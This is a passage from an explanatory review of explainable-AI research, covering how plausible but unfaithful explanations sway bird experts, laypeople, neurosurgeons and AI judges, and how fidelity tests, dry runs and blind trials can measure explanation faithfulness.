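About half of the participants saw text explanations, such as a description of a small yellow bird with black and white wings. The text counted as wrong if it did not fit the species the AI had named. The others saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird in question. These counted as wrong if at least two of them showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

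A wrong set of photographs could still be faithful to the model. Software chose the photographs by comparing image features extracted by a neural network. If the AI's answer was based on those features, three photographs of three different species could accurately show that the network did not distinguish those species well. As with the X-rays, "wrong" here means that the explanation did not make sense as support for the answer.

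Morrison and colleagues counted how often participants switched to the right answer when the AI was right and their first answer was wrong. They also counted how often participants kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong.

| Readers and explanation | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, matching photographs | 56% | 29% |
| Experts, mismatched photographs | 40% | 57% |
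| Non-experts, matching photographs | 91% | 4% |
| Non-experts, mismatched photographs | 65% | 6% |
| Non-experts, right text | 89% | 5% |
| Non-experts, wrong text | 86% | 0% |

The experts resisted wrong advice far better than the non-experts, who gave up nearly all of their right answers. The non-experts' result is based on very few decisions, because they had correctly identified only 6% to 8% of the birds before they saw any advice.

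The bird experts were often misled when the photographs matched the AI's wrong answer. When the AI named the wrong species and showed three photographs of that species, experts kept their own right answer only 29% of the time, compared with 57% when the photographs did not match the AI's answer. They apparently took three consistent photographs as good evidence, and several participants wrote that they found such sets more convincing. Knowing birds helped the experts notice when a set was mixed, but not when a consistent set supported a wrong answer.

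When the explanations were text, the experts' decisions hardly depended on whether the explanation was right. Experts switched to right advice 43% of the time with one kind of explanation, right or wrong, and 50% with the other. They kept their own right answers 40% of the time with one kind and 49% with the other. The paper's account of which figures belong to right explanations and which to wrong ones does not match the values it plots. A description such as "a white belly and a grey head" fits many species, so it may have given experts little to test.

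The four combinations in these comparisons used different photographs, so some of the difference between matching and mismatched photographs could come from the birds themselves. A bird whose nearest matches belong to several species is probably more unusual or harder to identify. Morrison and colleagues showed different participants different images, which helps, but they had only about ten images for each combination.

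They also varied the wording, from "this is definitely" to "this might be", and found no effect on reliance. Kayser and colleagues suggest that their participants may have relied too much on text because its style was assertive and human-like. The bird experiment is evidence against assertive wording being the main reason, although its sentences were short and formulaic. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, report that people's cognitive style also matters, and that its influence depends on the kind of explanation.

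### Right advice with a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation can make people less likely to follow correct advice. With mismatched photographs, the share of wrong first answers that non-experts corrected fell from 91% to 65%. Among experts it fell from 56% to 40%, a difference that was only weakly significant (p = 0.10). The experts' rate fell less, but it also started lower because they trusted the AI less in general.

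The effect on accuracy was larger for photographs than for text. Non-experts identified 49.3% of the birds with matching photographs and 36.7% with mismatched ones, compared with 48.8% with correct text and 42.9% with incorrect text. (The 2023 paper mislabels which kind of explanation these figures belong to. The group sizes show the correct assignment, as does a workshop version by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*.) The AI was right half of the time, so non-experts who scored 49% did about as well as they would have by copying its answers.

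The experts identified 46% to 48% of the birds alone and 55% to 57% with the AI's help. Together, they did better than either the experts or the AI did alone, even when the explanations were wrong. This is the experiment's best evidence that expertise protects people from wrong explanations, but it concerns only their final answers and does not show that they knew which explanations were wrong.

### Learning false distinctions

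People also learn from explanations, so a wrong one could still do harm after they stop using the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 laypeople in the United States, who had to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, 12 with one of four kinds of support, and then six more alone. The AI's answer was always right, so any harm had to come from the explanation.

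GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones described features of the other two styles, but the researchers made sure that a reader could not refute them just by looking at the picture. For example, an explanation might say that a façade is Art Nouveau because its windows are symmetrical. The windows are symmetrical, but symmetry is a sign of Georgian architecture. A reader who checks the photograph will find nothing wrong and may wrongly learn that symmetrical windows are a sign of Art Nouveau.

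The table shows the percentage of buildings participants classified correctly and a score for how well they described the three styles at the end.

| Support | With support | Afterwards, alone | Change from first test | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
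| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

During the collaboration, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with right ones. Some of those with wrong explanations overrode the AI, even though it was always right.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Spitzer and colleagues report impaired procedural knowledge there, but people who had seen wrong explanations still improved by 11.2 points. Their final accuracy was not significantly lower than that of people who had seen only the AI's answers (63.3% against 65.4%), and the difference from people who had seen correct explanations was uncertain (p = 0.085). They probably learned something from seeing 12 correctly labeled buildings, even though the explanations were wrong.

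The paper also cites the drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended. Compared with the group that never had help, the additional drop was 13.1 points after wrong explanations and 12.9 points after answers alone. The two figures are nearly equal, so the drop mostly reflects the loss of an assistant that was always right.

The descriptions are better evidence, because people who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human raters. So people seem to have learned some false distinctions that they could repeat in words, although these did little measurable harm to their classification of new buildings.

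Participants trusted the AI about as much after wrong explanations (47.1% on average) as after right ones (48.8%) or answers alone (44.7%). No experts took part, so the study can't show whether expertise would have protected anyone from being misled. The participants resemble students or trainees, who use an AI system partly to learn the rules they would need to check it.

### Neurosurgeons who changed their minds

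Explanations may have less effect, good or bad, on specialists who already know the rules. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added. The second increase was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.

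The 31% sounds alarming, but it probably represents few decisions. Thirty-five surgeons reading 25 scans make 875 decisions, so a gain of 0.8 points is about seven more right answers. If each change was either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and 31% went the wrong way, then

0.69 × changes − 0.31 × changes = 7

which gives about 18 changes, roughly 13 for the better and 5 or 6 for the worse. On that assumption, the heat maps altered about 2% of the decisions. The order was fixed, so some of those changes may simply have come from looking at the scan a third time.

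Other experiments in the same review tested wrong advice more directly. In one, ten clinicians accepted 86% of an AI's predictions in cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores for the features. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. The radiologist experiment matters most because its participants were specialists doing their own job.

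Heat maps that accurately exposed a biased model did little to help Jabbour's clinicians, so making an explanation faithful is not enough. The review finds more promise in formats that make clinicians compare evidence or cases. In one small experiment, ten clinicians became more accurate when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In another, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map. But similar cases that all supported the AI's answer misled the bird experts, so the choice of cases must matter a great deal.

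### Plausible explanations and AI judges

In each of these experiments, good and poor explanations were shown with different cases or to different readers, or the wrong explanations came only with correct advice. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by testing AI judges, which can judge the same answer repeatedly without remembering it. These judges are language models that can read images, and developers use them to grade other models' answers.

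Fourteen judges each saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer without an explanation and with several kinds of explanation, all of which argued for the answer whether it was right or wrong.

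| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled judges as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. After a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect".

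The judges also rejected fewer right answers, which suggests that they had become more lenient without becoming worse at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separates the two. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

strictness = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and smaller shares become negative). With the average rates in the table, a plain justification changes discrimination from 0.54 to 0.61, which is hardly a change, and strictness from −0.46 to −0.84, which is a large one. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect. Text seems to have affected Kayser's participants similarly, since it raised agreement with both right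 and wrong advice.

Empty and irrelevant explanations made the judges stricter instead. Generic text had only a slight effect, but when Cai and colleagues attached the reasoning for a different question, all 14 judges became much stricter and rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the right answers. The judges evidently responded to whether the text supported the answer, as the bird experts responded to whether the photographs matched.

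Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. In a separate test with 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation and 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points when persuasive explanations were added. The test used only deliberately persuasive explanations, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary justification would have the same effect on easy questions.

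Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main test when they saw explanations. Cai and colleagues also tried giving ten of the judges instructions, such as to answer the question first or to judge conservatively. Both instructions raised the average rejection of wrong answers, but the conservative one helped one judge by 22.7 points and slightly hurt another.

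Adding a visual cue led to worse decisions, the opposite of Kayser's result for text with a heat map. In a further test, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain justification, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named. The box marked that object even when the answer was wrong, so it always appeared to support the answer. Kayser's heat maps came from the network and sometimes highlighted places that made no sense for the diagnosis. A second source of evidence probably helps only if it can contradict the first.

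### When expertise protects

Experiments have had seemingly conflicting results on whether expertise protects people from wrong explanations, and much of the difference corresponds to how well participants could check the answer themselves. Their accuracy without help is a rough measure of this ability.

| Readers | Right without help | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, birds | 6–8% | Kept 0–6% of their own right answers |
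| Experts, birds | 46–48% | Kept 29–57% of their own right answers |
| AI judges, main questions | 52% | Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 13 points with an explanation |
| AI judges, easy questions | 93% | Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 7 points with an explanation |

The bird and judge results use different measures, so only the rows within each pair are comparable. In both pairs, readers who were better able to check the answer resisted wrong explanations more, but not completely. The experts also differed from the non-experts in other ways, such as confidence in their own judgement.

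By this measure, chest X-rays are a difficult case. The radiologists who set the reference answers for Kayser and colleagues agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If three radiologists often disagree about whether a finding is present, a junior doctor can't easily overrule an AI system that reports one and gives a plausible reason. The same doctor would be much less likely to be misled about a broken wrist, which most people who read X-rays can see for themselves.

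Checking an explanation is less useful than checking the answer. In the architecture study, every wrong explanation pointed to features that were visible in the photograph, so looking at the building would not have exposed the error. A radiologist who reads that the lower left lung is cloudy can confirm that it is, but the cloudiness may have a cause other than pneumonia, and the network may have relied on something else.

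Expertise helps most against wrong explanations that are also implausible, but its effect on the decision depends on whether the AI's advice is right. Mismatched photographs helped the bird experts keep their own right answers when the advice was wrong, but also made them less likely to switch to the right species when the advice was right. In both cases the experts were reacting to how well the explanation fitted the answer, which is a poor guide when a system can produce a fitting explanation for any answer.

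## How much an expert's approval can prove, and what to test instead

An expert's approval is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if experts approve faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = approval rate for faithful explanations / approval rate for unfaithful explanations

If the ratio is 1, approval provides no evidence about fidelity.

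### What one approval is worth

Suppose that radiologists approve 80% of faithful heat maps and 72% of unfaithful ones (both figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that a map is faithful by 80/72, or about 1.11. Someone who thought a map had a 50% chance of being faithful should raise that to about 53% after an approval.

A rejection would be slightly more informative than an approval. Radiologists reject 20% of the faithful maps and 28% of the unfaithful ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.71, so a rejection would lower the probability that a map is faithful from 50% to 42%.

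The ratio doesn't depend on how generous the experts are. A harsh expert who approves only 10% of faithful maps and 2% of unfaithful ones has a ratio of 5. One approval from that expert raises the probability that a map is faithful from 50% to 83%.

The ratio could be below 1 for some comparisons. The eye clinicians on Singh's panel gave their highest ratings to Deep Taylor decomposition and Guided Backpropagation, two methods that had failed weight-randomisation tests on other networks. If those methods were also less faithful on the retinal network, the clinicians' approval was evidence against fidelity.

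### Twenty approvals

Approval from twenty experts would multiply the odds by about 8 (1.11 multiplied by itself twenty times), raising the probability from 50% to 89%. This calculation is valid only if the experts make their mistakes independently, so that when one radiologist wrongly approves an unfaithful map, the next is no more likely than usual to do the same.

Radiologists who all compare the map with the same anatomy will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, every radiologist approves any map that traces the lesion and rejects all others, so twenty radiologists will always agree. If 80% of faithful maps and 72% of unfaithful ones trace the lesion, twenty approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1.11 (80/72), the same as one approval.

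Real panels fall between these extremes. A rule of thumb from survey statistics treats n judgements with an average correlation of r as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Most pairs of clinicians on Singh's panel gave ratings that correlated at about 0.5, so the 14 clinicians count as about 1.9 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because the rule should count only shared errors, and the clinicians may have agreed partly because some maps really were better.

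### When approval becomes the target

Approval is even weaker evidence when developers adjust explanations until experts like them, because unfaithful explanations then win approval too. He et al. did something close to this with their insulin system.

The system's explanations give scores to single features and to pairs of features, such as yesterday's insulin dose together with yesterday's blood glucose. To calculate them, software replaces some of the patient's values, records how the model's recommended dose changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. He and colleagues added penalties for conflicts with medical knowledge, so that the software chose the scores that minimised

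misfit to the model's outputs + λ × conflict with medical rules

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (each rule had its own). The rules covered changes in blood glucose, other diabetes drugs, missing records, which glucose readings matter most for a dose, and the interaction of glucose with insulin. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the engineers revised the rules until the panel agreed that the results matched medical common sense. The insulin model itself did not change.

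Three endocrinologists then compared the original and final explanations of 40 cases without knowing which version they were reading.

| Measure | Original | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' three most important features found among the explanation's top ten | 58.6% | 80.6% |
| Items that named a relevant feature | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Items that also had the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Items that also had a suitable size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

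"Right" here means consistent with medical guidance, because the experts judged what should affect an insulin dose, not what affected the model's output. The figures show a large gain in plausibility.

The penalties can reduce fidelity. Without them, the software picks the scores that best fit the model's outputs, so changing those scores can't improve the fit. But the original scores are noisy, because the software tries only a sample of the possible replacements. The penalty may remove some of that noise and make the explanation more accurate if the model follows the medical rule, but it hides the fault if the model breaks the rule.

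One of the paper's examples shows the danger. A patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3 the previous day, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. He and colleagues call this wrong, because high glucose after a reduced dose is no reason to give less insulin. After they added the constraint, the combination raised the dose, according to the new explanation.

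To find out what the model really did, someone would have to run it again. Suppose it recommends these doses (the numbers are invented):

| Yesterday's dose | Yesterday's glucose | Recommended dose today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 11.7 | 5.0 units |
| 3 units | 11.7 | 4.5 units |
| 6 units | 14.8 | 5.6 units |
| 3 units | 14.8 | 4.2 units |

Lowering yesterday's dose reduces the recommendation by 0.5 units, and raising the glucose increases it by 0.6, so making both changes would give 5.1 units if their effects simply added. The model recommends 4.2, so the interaction between the two changes lowers the dose by 0.9 units. In that case, the original explanation correctly revealed a dangerous fault that the medically approved version concealed.

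The original sign may also have been misleading. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of common methods, a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature will increase the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. In one of its two set-ups, the scores correlated at 0.26 with the features' importance but at −0.05 with the direction of their effects. A strange sign is therefore a good reason to rerun the model, but not to change the sign.

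He and colleagues do not report how well the final explanations matched the model's behaviour. They checked the explanations against medical knowledge, had experts rate them, and repeated the analysis with a different fitting procedure. They also measured permutation importance, which is how much worse the model's predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled among patients. This tests the model, but it gives one unsigned number per feature for the whole dataset, so it could not detect a changed sign in one patient's explanation. They could have reported the explanations' error in fitting the model's outputs before and after adding the constraints, since the software already calculates it.

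That check would have been valuable because the unconstrained methods may have been right about the model. Integrated gradients and SHAP both ranked past insulin doses as crucial, and for some types of insulin they gave blood glucose little importance. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the explanations needed improvement. But permutation importance also ranked earlier doses as influential, so the model may partly be repeating what previous doctors prescribed, which a clinician would want to know.

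### Training the model to have better-looking maps

He and his colleagues changed only the explanations. Other researchers train the model itself so that its attributions match what people mark as important, hoping it will learn to use the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether it does in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three spurious cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture.

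Some of their training procedures penalised attribution outside the clothing or rewarded attribution that matched its outline. These made the maps much more plausible, raising the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they changed the network only a little, and accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points when the cue no longer predicted the label. Training the network on pictures showing only the clothing improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, although it helped less with the tint, which also covered the clothing. Neither approach reliably improved fidelity.

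### The case against plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that developers should not use plausibility to select or improve methods for explainable AI (XAI). The practice is common. The paper cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers that evaluated a new method quantitatively measured its plausibility, more than measured any other criterion. In a separate study, 8 of 25 machine-learning practitioners chose a method because of its plausibility.

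Part of the argument is that plausibility depends on both the model and the explanation method. If developers keep the method fixed and train the model to give plausible explanations, the model may learn better features. If they keep the model fixed and look for a more plausible method, as with the insulin system, the model makes the same mistakes but the explanations of them become more convincing. Among 16 heat-map methods for brain scans, those with more plausible maps on average also produced more plausible maps for wrong predictions. This was almost bound to happen, since the methods explained the same networks with the same errors, but it is still a drawback of choosing the method with the most plausible maps.

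The paper also proves that plausible explanations can't make a person and an AI system better together than the better of the two alone, if the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong predictions. Suppose a doctor accepts the AI's answer with probability a, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise gives their own. Then

team accuracy = a × AI accuracy + (1 − a) × doctor's accuracy

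This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the doctor is right 75% of the time, and the doctor accepts 90% of the AI's answers, the team is right 84% of the time. But suppose right answers come with more plausible explanations, so the doctor accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.75 × (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.50), or about 90%, better than either alone.

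The proof assumes that the doctor's decision to accept an answer depends only on how plausible the explanation is. Experts also judge the answer itself, which may be why Morrison's bird experts and the AI did better together than either did alone, even when the explanations were wrong. Still, plausibility does seem to influence experts. In the brain-scan experiment, 35 neurosurgeons rated the heat maps' plausibility at 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. Some of this difference may be because surgeons who already agreed with the AI rated its maps more generously.

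### Fidelity first, then judgement

A year earlier, the same group had proposed a role for experts' judgement. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers first establish that an explanation method is truthful, the paper's word for faithful, and then test whether its explanations look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. If they do, doctors can use their knowledge to catch the model's errors. One neurosurgeon in the study said that they would not trust a system that relied on areas outside the tumour, but would be "very reassured that the system is telling me that".

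The lung classifier example from earlier shows why the order matters. Faithful maps marked the diseased part 95% of the time if the model used it and 5% if it didn't, while unfaithful maps marked it 60% of the time either way. Suppose experts approve a map exactly when it marks the diseased part. The likelihood ratio of an approval, this time as evidence that the model uses the diseased part, then depends on what share of the maps are faithful.

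| Share of maps that are faithful | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19 |
| 90% | 8.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.4 |

The same approval from the same expert can therefore be strong evidence about the model or almost none. Even if only 10% of the maps are unfaithful, the ratio falls by more than half.

### Sixteen methods on brain and knee scans

Jin and colleagues applied both steps to 16 heat-map methods. They trained networks to grade brain tumours (89.5% accurate) and to detect torn cartilage in the knee (AUC 0.79). To test fidelity, they removed parts of each scan, starting with the highest-ranked, much as Ayhan and colleagues had done, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing parts in random order. A score of zero means the map did no better than a random ranking.

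They also created artificial brain scans in which they controlled what the network could learn. Each case had four types of MRI image. In one type, the tumour's shape always matched its grade, round for one grade and irregular for the other. Tests confirmed that the network relied on that type, so a correct map had to mark the tumour there. A map that did so perfectly would score 1.

The last column of the table shows the median plausibility of the maps for right and wrong predictions on the real brain scans. Jin and colleagues calculated plausibility from doctors' outlines of the tumours, taking into account how much each type of image mattered.

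| Method | Removal test, brain | Removal test, knee | Artificial tumours | Plausibility, right / wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.24 |
| Plain gradient | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.50 |

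On the knee scans, none of the methods the team tested did noticeably better than a random ranking. On the brain scans, Guided Backpropagation did best overall. This is some evidence against dismissing it because of the weight-randomisation test, but the artificial tumours probably suited it, since they differed in the shape of their outline and the method draws outlines.

The maps were also little use for catching the brain network's mistakes. Guided Backpropagation's maps were almost as plausible when the network was wrong as when it was right. Occlusion's median plausibility differed clearly between right and wrong predictions, but the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to have used plausibility to tell them apart. No method showed a difference on the knee scans. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods is suitable for clinical use.

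Doctors' judgements would add more noise. Agreement among the doctors who rated the brain heat maps was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum, and on another measure it was close to zero. The recommendation to establish fidelity first and then use experts' judgement is sound in principle, but these methods did not meet the fidelity condition and the doctors had trouble judging the heat maps.

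### Tests of fidelity that disagree

LIME ranked near the top in the removal test on real brain scans and near the bottom on artificial tumours. Across all 16 methods, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero (−0.05), so a developer who replaces experts' approval with a fidelity test still has to choose which test to use.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria apply to explanations that pick out a few features. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score falls when only those features remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when those features are removed, and a large fall is good.

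They can conflict, as in this invented fraud model. Its score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if at least one of two address checks fails, and rises by 0.3 if the buyer's device is new. A payment with all three warning signs scores 0.9. One explanation names the first address check and another names the new device.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature | Fall in sufficiency test | Fall in comprehensiveness test |
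|---|---|---|---|---|
| First address check | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New device | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The address check scores higher on sufficiency because it contributes more by itself, but the device scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing one address check changes nothing while the other still fails. Both results are correct. An analyst who wants to know what could have triggered the alert needs sufficiency, and a customer who wants to know what to change needs comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that developers should justify their choice of criterion by the purpose of the explanation.

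*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when a test ranks attribution methods by removing features, the ranking depends strongly on what replaces those features, such as noise or plausible content.

### Planting a feature the model must use

Researchers can avoid some of these choices by ensuring in advance that a model uses known features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that planting a cue does not ensure this, because a network may ignore the cue and use the original picture. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on planted backgrounds, they found that a network could do well using only the animal or only the background, so nobody could know which of the two a correct map should mark.

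They solve this by weakening the link between the original pictures and their labels. They keep each picture's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels become random, and a network that looks only at the original picture will be right about half the time. They then alter the pictures that have one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that is right more than 95% of the time must be using the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the altered region.

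Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar species of birds apart, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of networks that passed the 95% mark. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution on altered regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have scored 40%. According to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, most methods barely reached a random baseline of 50% and some fell below it. (In the paper the baseline varies with the size of the altered region, so 50% is a simplification.)

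The methods were better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. A network can label a picture "negative" because it has no watermark, and the correct map would then mark an empty corner. A doctor reading a map for a negative diagnosis therefore has particular reason to be cautious. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

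Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They randomly labelled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. Many people read attention weights as explanations, but these words received only 8.6% of the total weight, close to their 7.9% share of the text.

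Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before anyone uses an attribution method on a real model. The dry run needs no experts and has a clear right answer. But it tests the method on a different model with an artificial cue, so a failure is more informative than a success. A method that finds a watermark may still miss the traces of a particular scanner, and Jin and colleagues' results on artificial tumours did not show which methods would do well on real ones.

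### A blind trial with known-bad explanations

A dry run shows whether a method works, but not whether experts can tell when it doesn't. Researchers can measure that by mixing explanations they know to be wrong, but that look plausible, into the set that experts judge. The fraud analysts' placebos came close to this, but they were easy to recognise as unreasonable.

Such a trial could use chest X-rays of healthy people, to which developers add artificial nodules and hospital tags. They train one network on X-rays labeled by whether they have a nodule, with tags added at random, and another on X-rays labeled by whether they have a tag, with nodules added at random. If both networks are accurate, the first must be using the nodule and the second the tag. Every X-ray used to test the experts has both, so both networks call it positive.

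For each network, the developers then collect maps that mark the nodule and maps that mark the tag. They can use real attribution methods, since Guided Backpropagation, for example, might well outline the nodule even for the network that uses the tag. Twenty radiologists each judge 40 maps in random order, ten for each combination of network and marked feature. For each map, they answer one question: "Does this map show what the network used?" Asking whether the map is clinically relevant would only measure plausibility.

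The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Map marks | Network uses | Map is | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | Nodule | Faithful | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Nodule | Tag | Known to be wrong | 144 of 200 | 72% |
| Tag | Tag | Faithful | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Tag | Nodule | Known to be wrong | 26 of 200 | 13% |

The likelihood ratio is 1.11 for maps that mark the nodule, as given at the start of this section, and 1.15 for maps that mark the tag. But the radiologists approved 76% of all nodule maps and only 14% of tag maps, so their approval depended heavily on plausibility and hardly at all on fidelity.

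If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.11 would run from 0.99 to 1.24. Even at 1.24, an approval would raise a 50% probability only to 55%. The real interval would be wider because each radiologist judged many maps.

A second group of radiologists could do the same task with a tool that covers part of the X-ray and shows the network's new score. If they approved 90% of the faithful nodule maps and 20% of the wrong ones, the ratio of the two approval rates would be 4.5. The improvement would come from testing the network, not from knowing more about nodules.

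This design has two limits. Radiologists who know that some maps are wrong will be more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. The likelihood ratio also applies only to the kinds of wrong map used in the trial. If half of the wrong maps had been maps of a different patient, the radiologists would have rejected most of those, and the ratio would have looked much better even though the radiologists were no better at spotting a plausible false map.

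### Faithful explanations that do not help

Another objection to fidelity tests in general is that a faithful explanation may be of no use to anyone. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to learn to predict an image network's answers, and about 720 passed the screening. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the maps could not give away the answers.

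One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three sessions, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. Heat maps also helped somewhat with a network that sorted leaves into two plant families. No method helped significantly with a network that often confused kit foxes and red foxes.

Colin and colleagues compared these results with a common fidelity score based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels. The score did not predict which methods helped people, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative. They suggest that heat maps failed with the foxes because the maps show only which parts of an image the network relied on. The two kinds of fox have similar faces, so marking the face doesn't explain how the network tells them apart.

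This is a good reason not to stop at a fidelity score, but it doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant, because the comparison used only six methods and one measure of fidelity. The study also included a control group whose heat maps marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network. In two of the three tasks, that group predicted slightly worse than people who saw no maps.

Colin and colleagues' task can also serve as a test of fidelity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Asking an expert to make such a prediction is better than asking whether the explanation looks right, because the prediction can be checked against the model.

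The participants were laypeople. Specialists could predict many of an accurate model's answers from their own knowledge, so testing them would need some care. Colin and colleagues faced the same problem with huskies and wolves, which most people can tell apart. They chose pictures so that the network was wrong about half of them, and anyone who simply named the animal would have scored 50%. Researchers could choose X-rays the same way for a trial with radiologists. A radiologist who scored well above 50% would then have learned something about the network. Comparing radiologists who had studied its heat maps with others who had not would show how much the maps helped.
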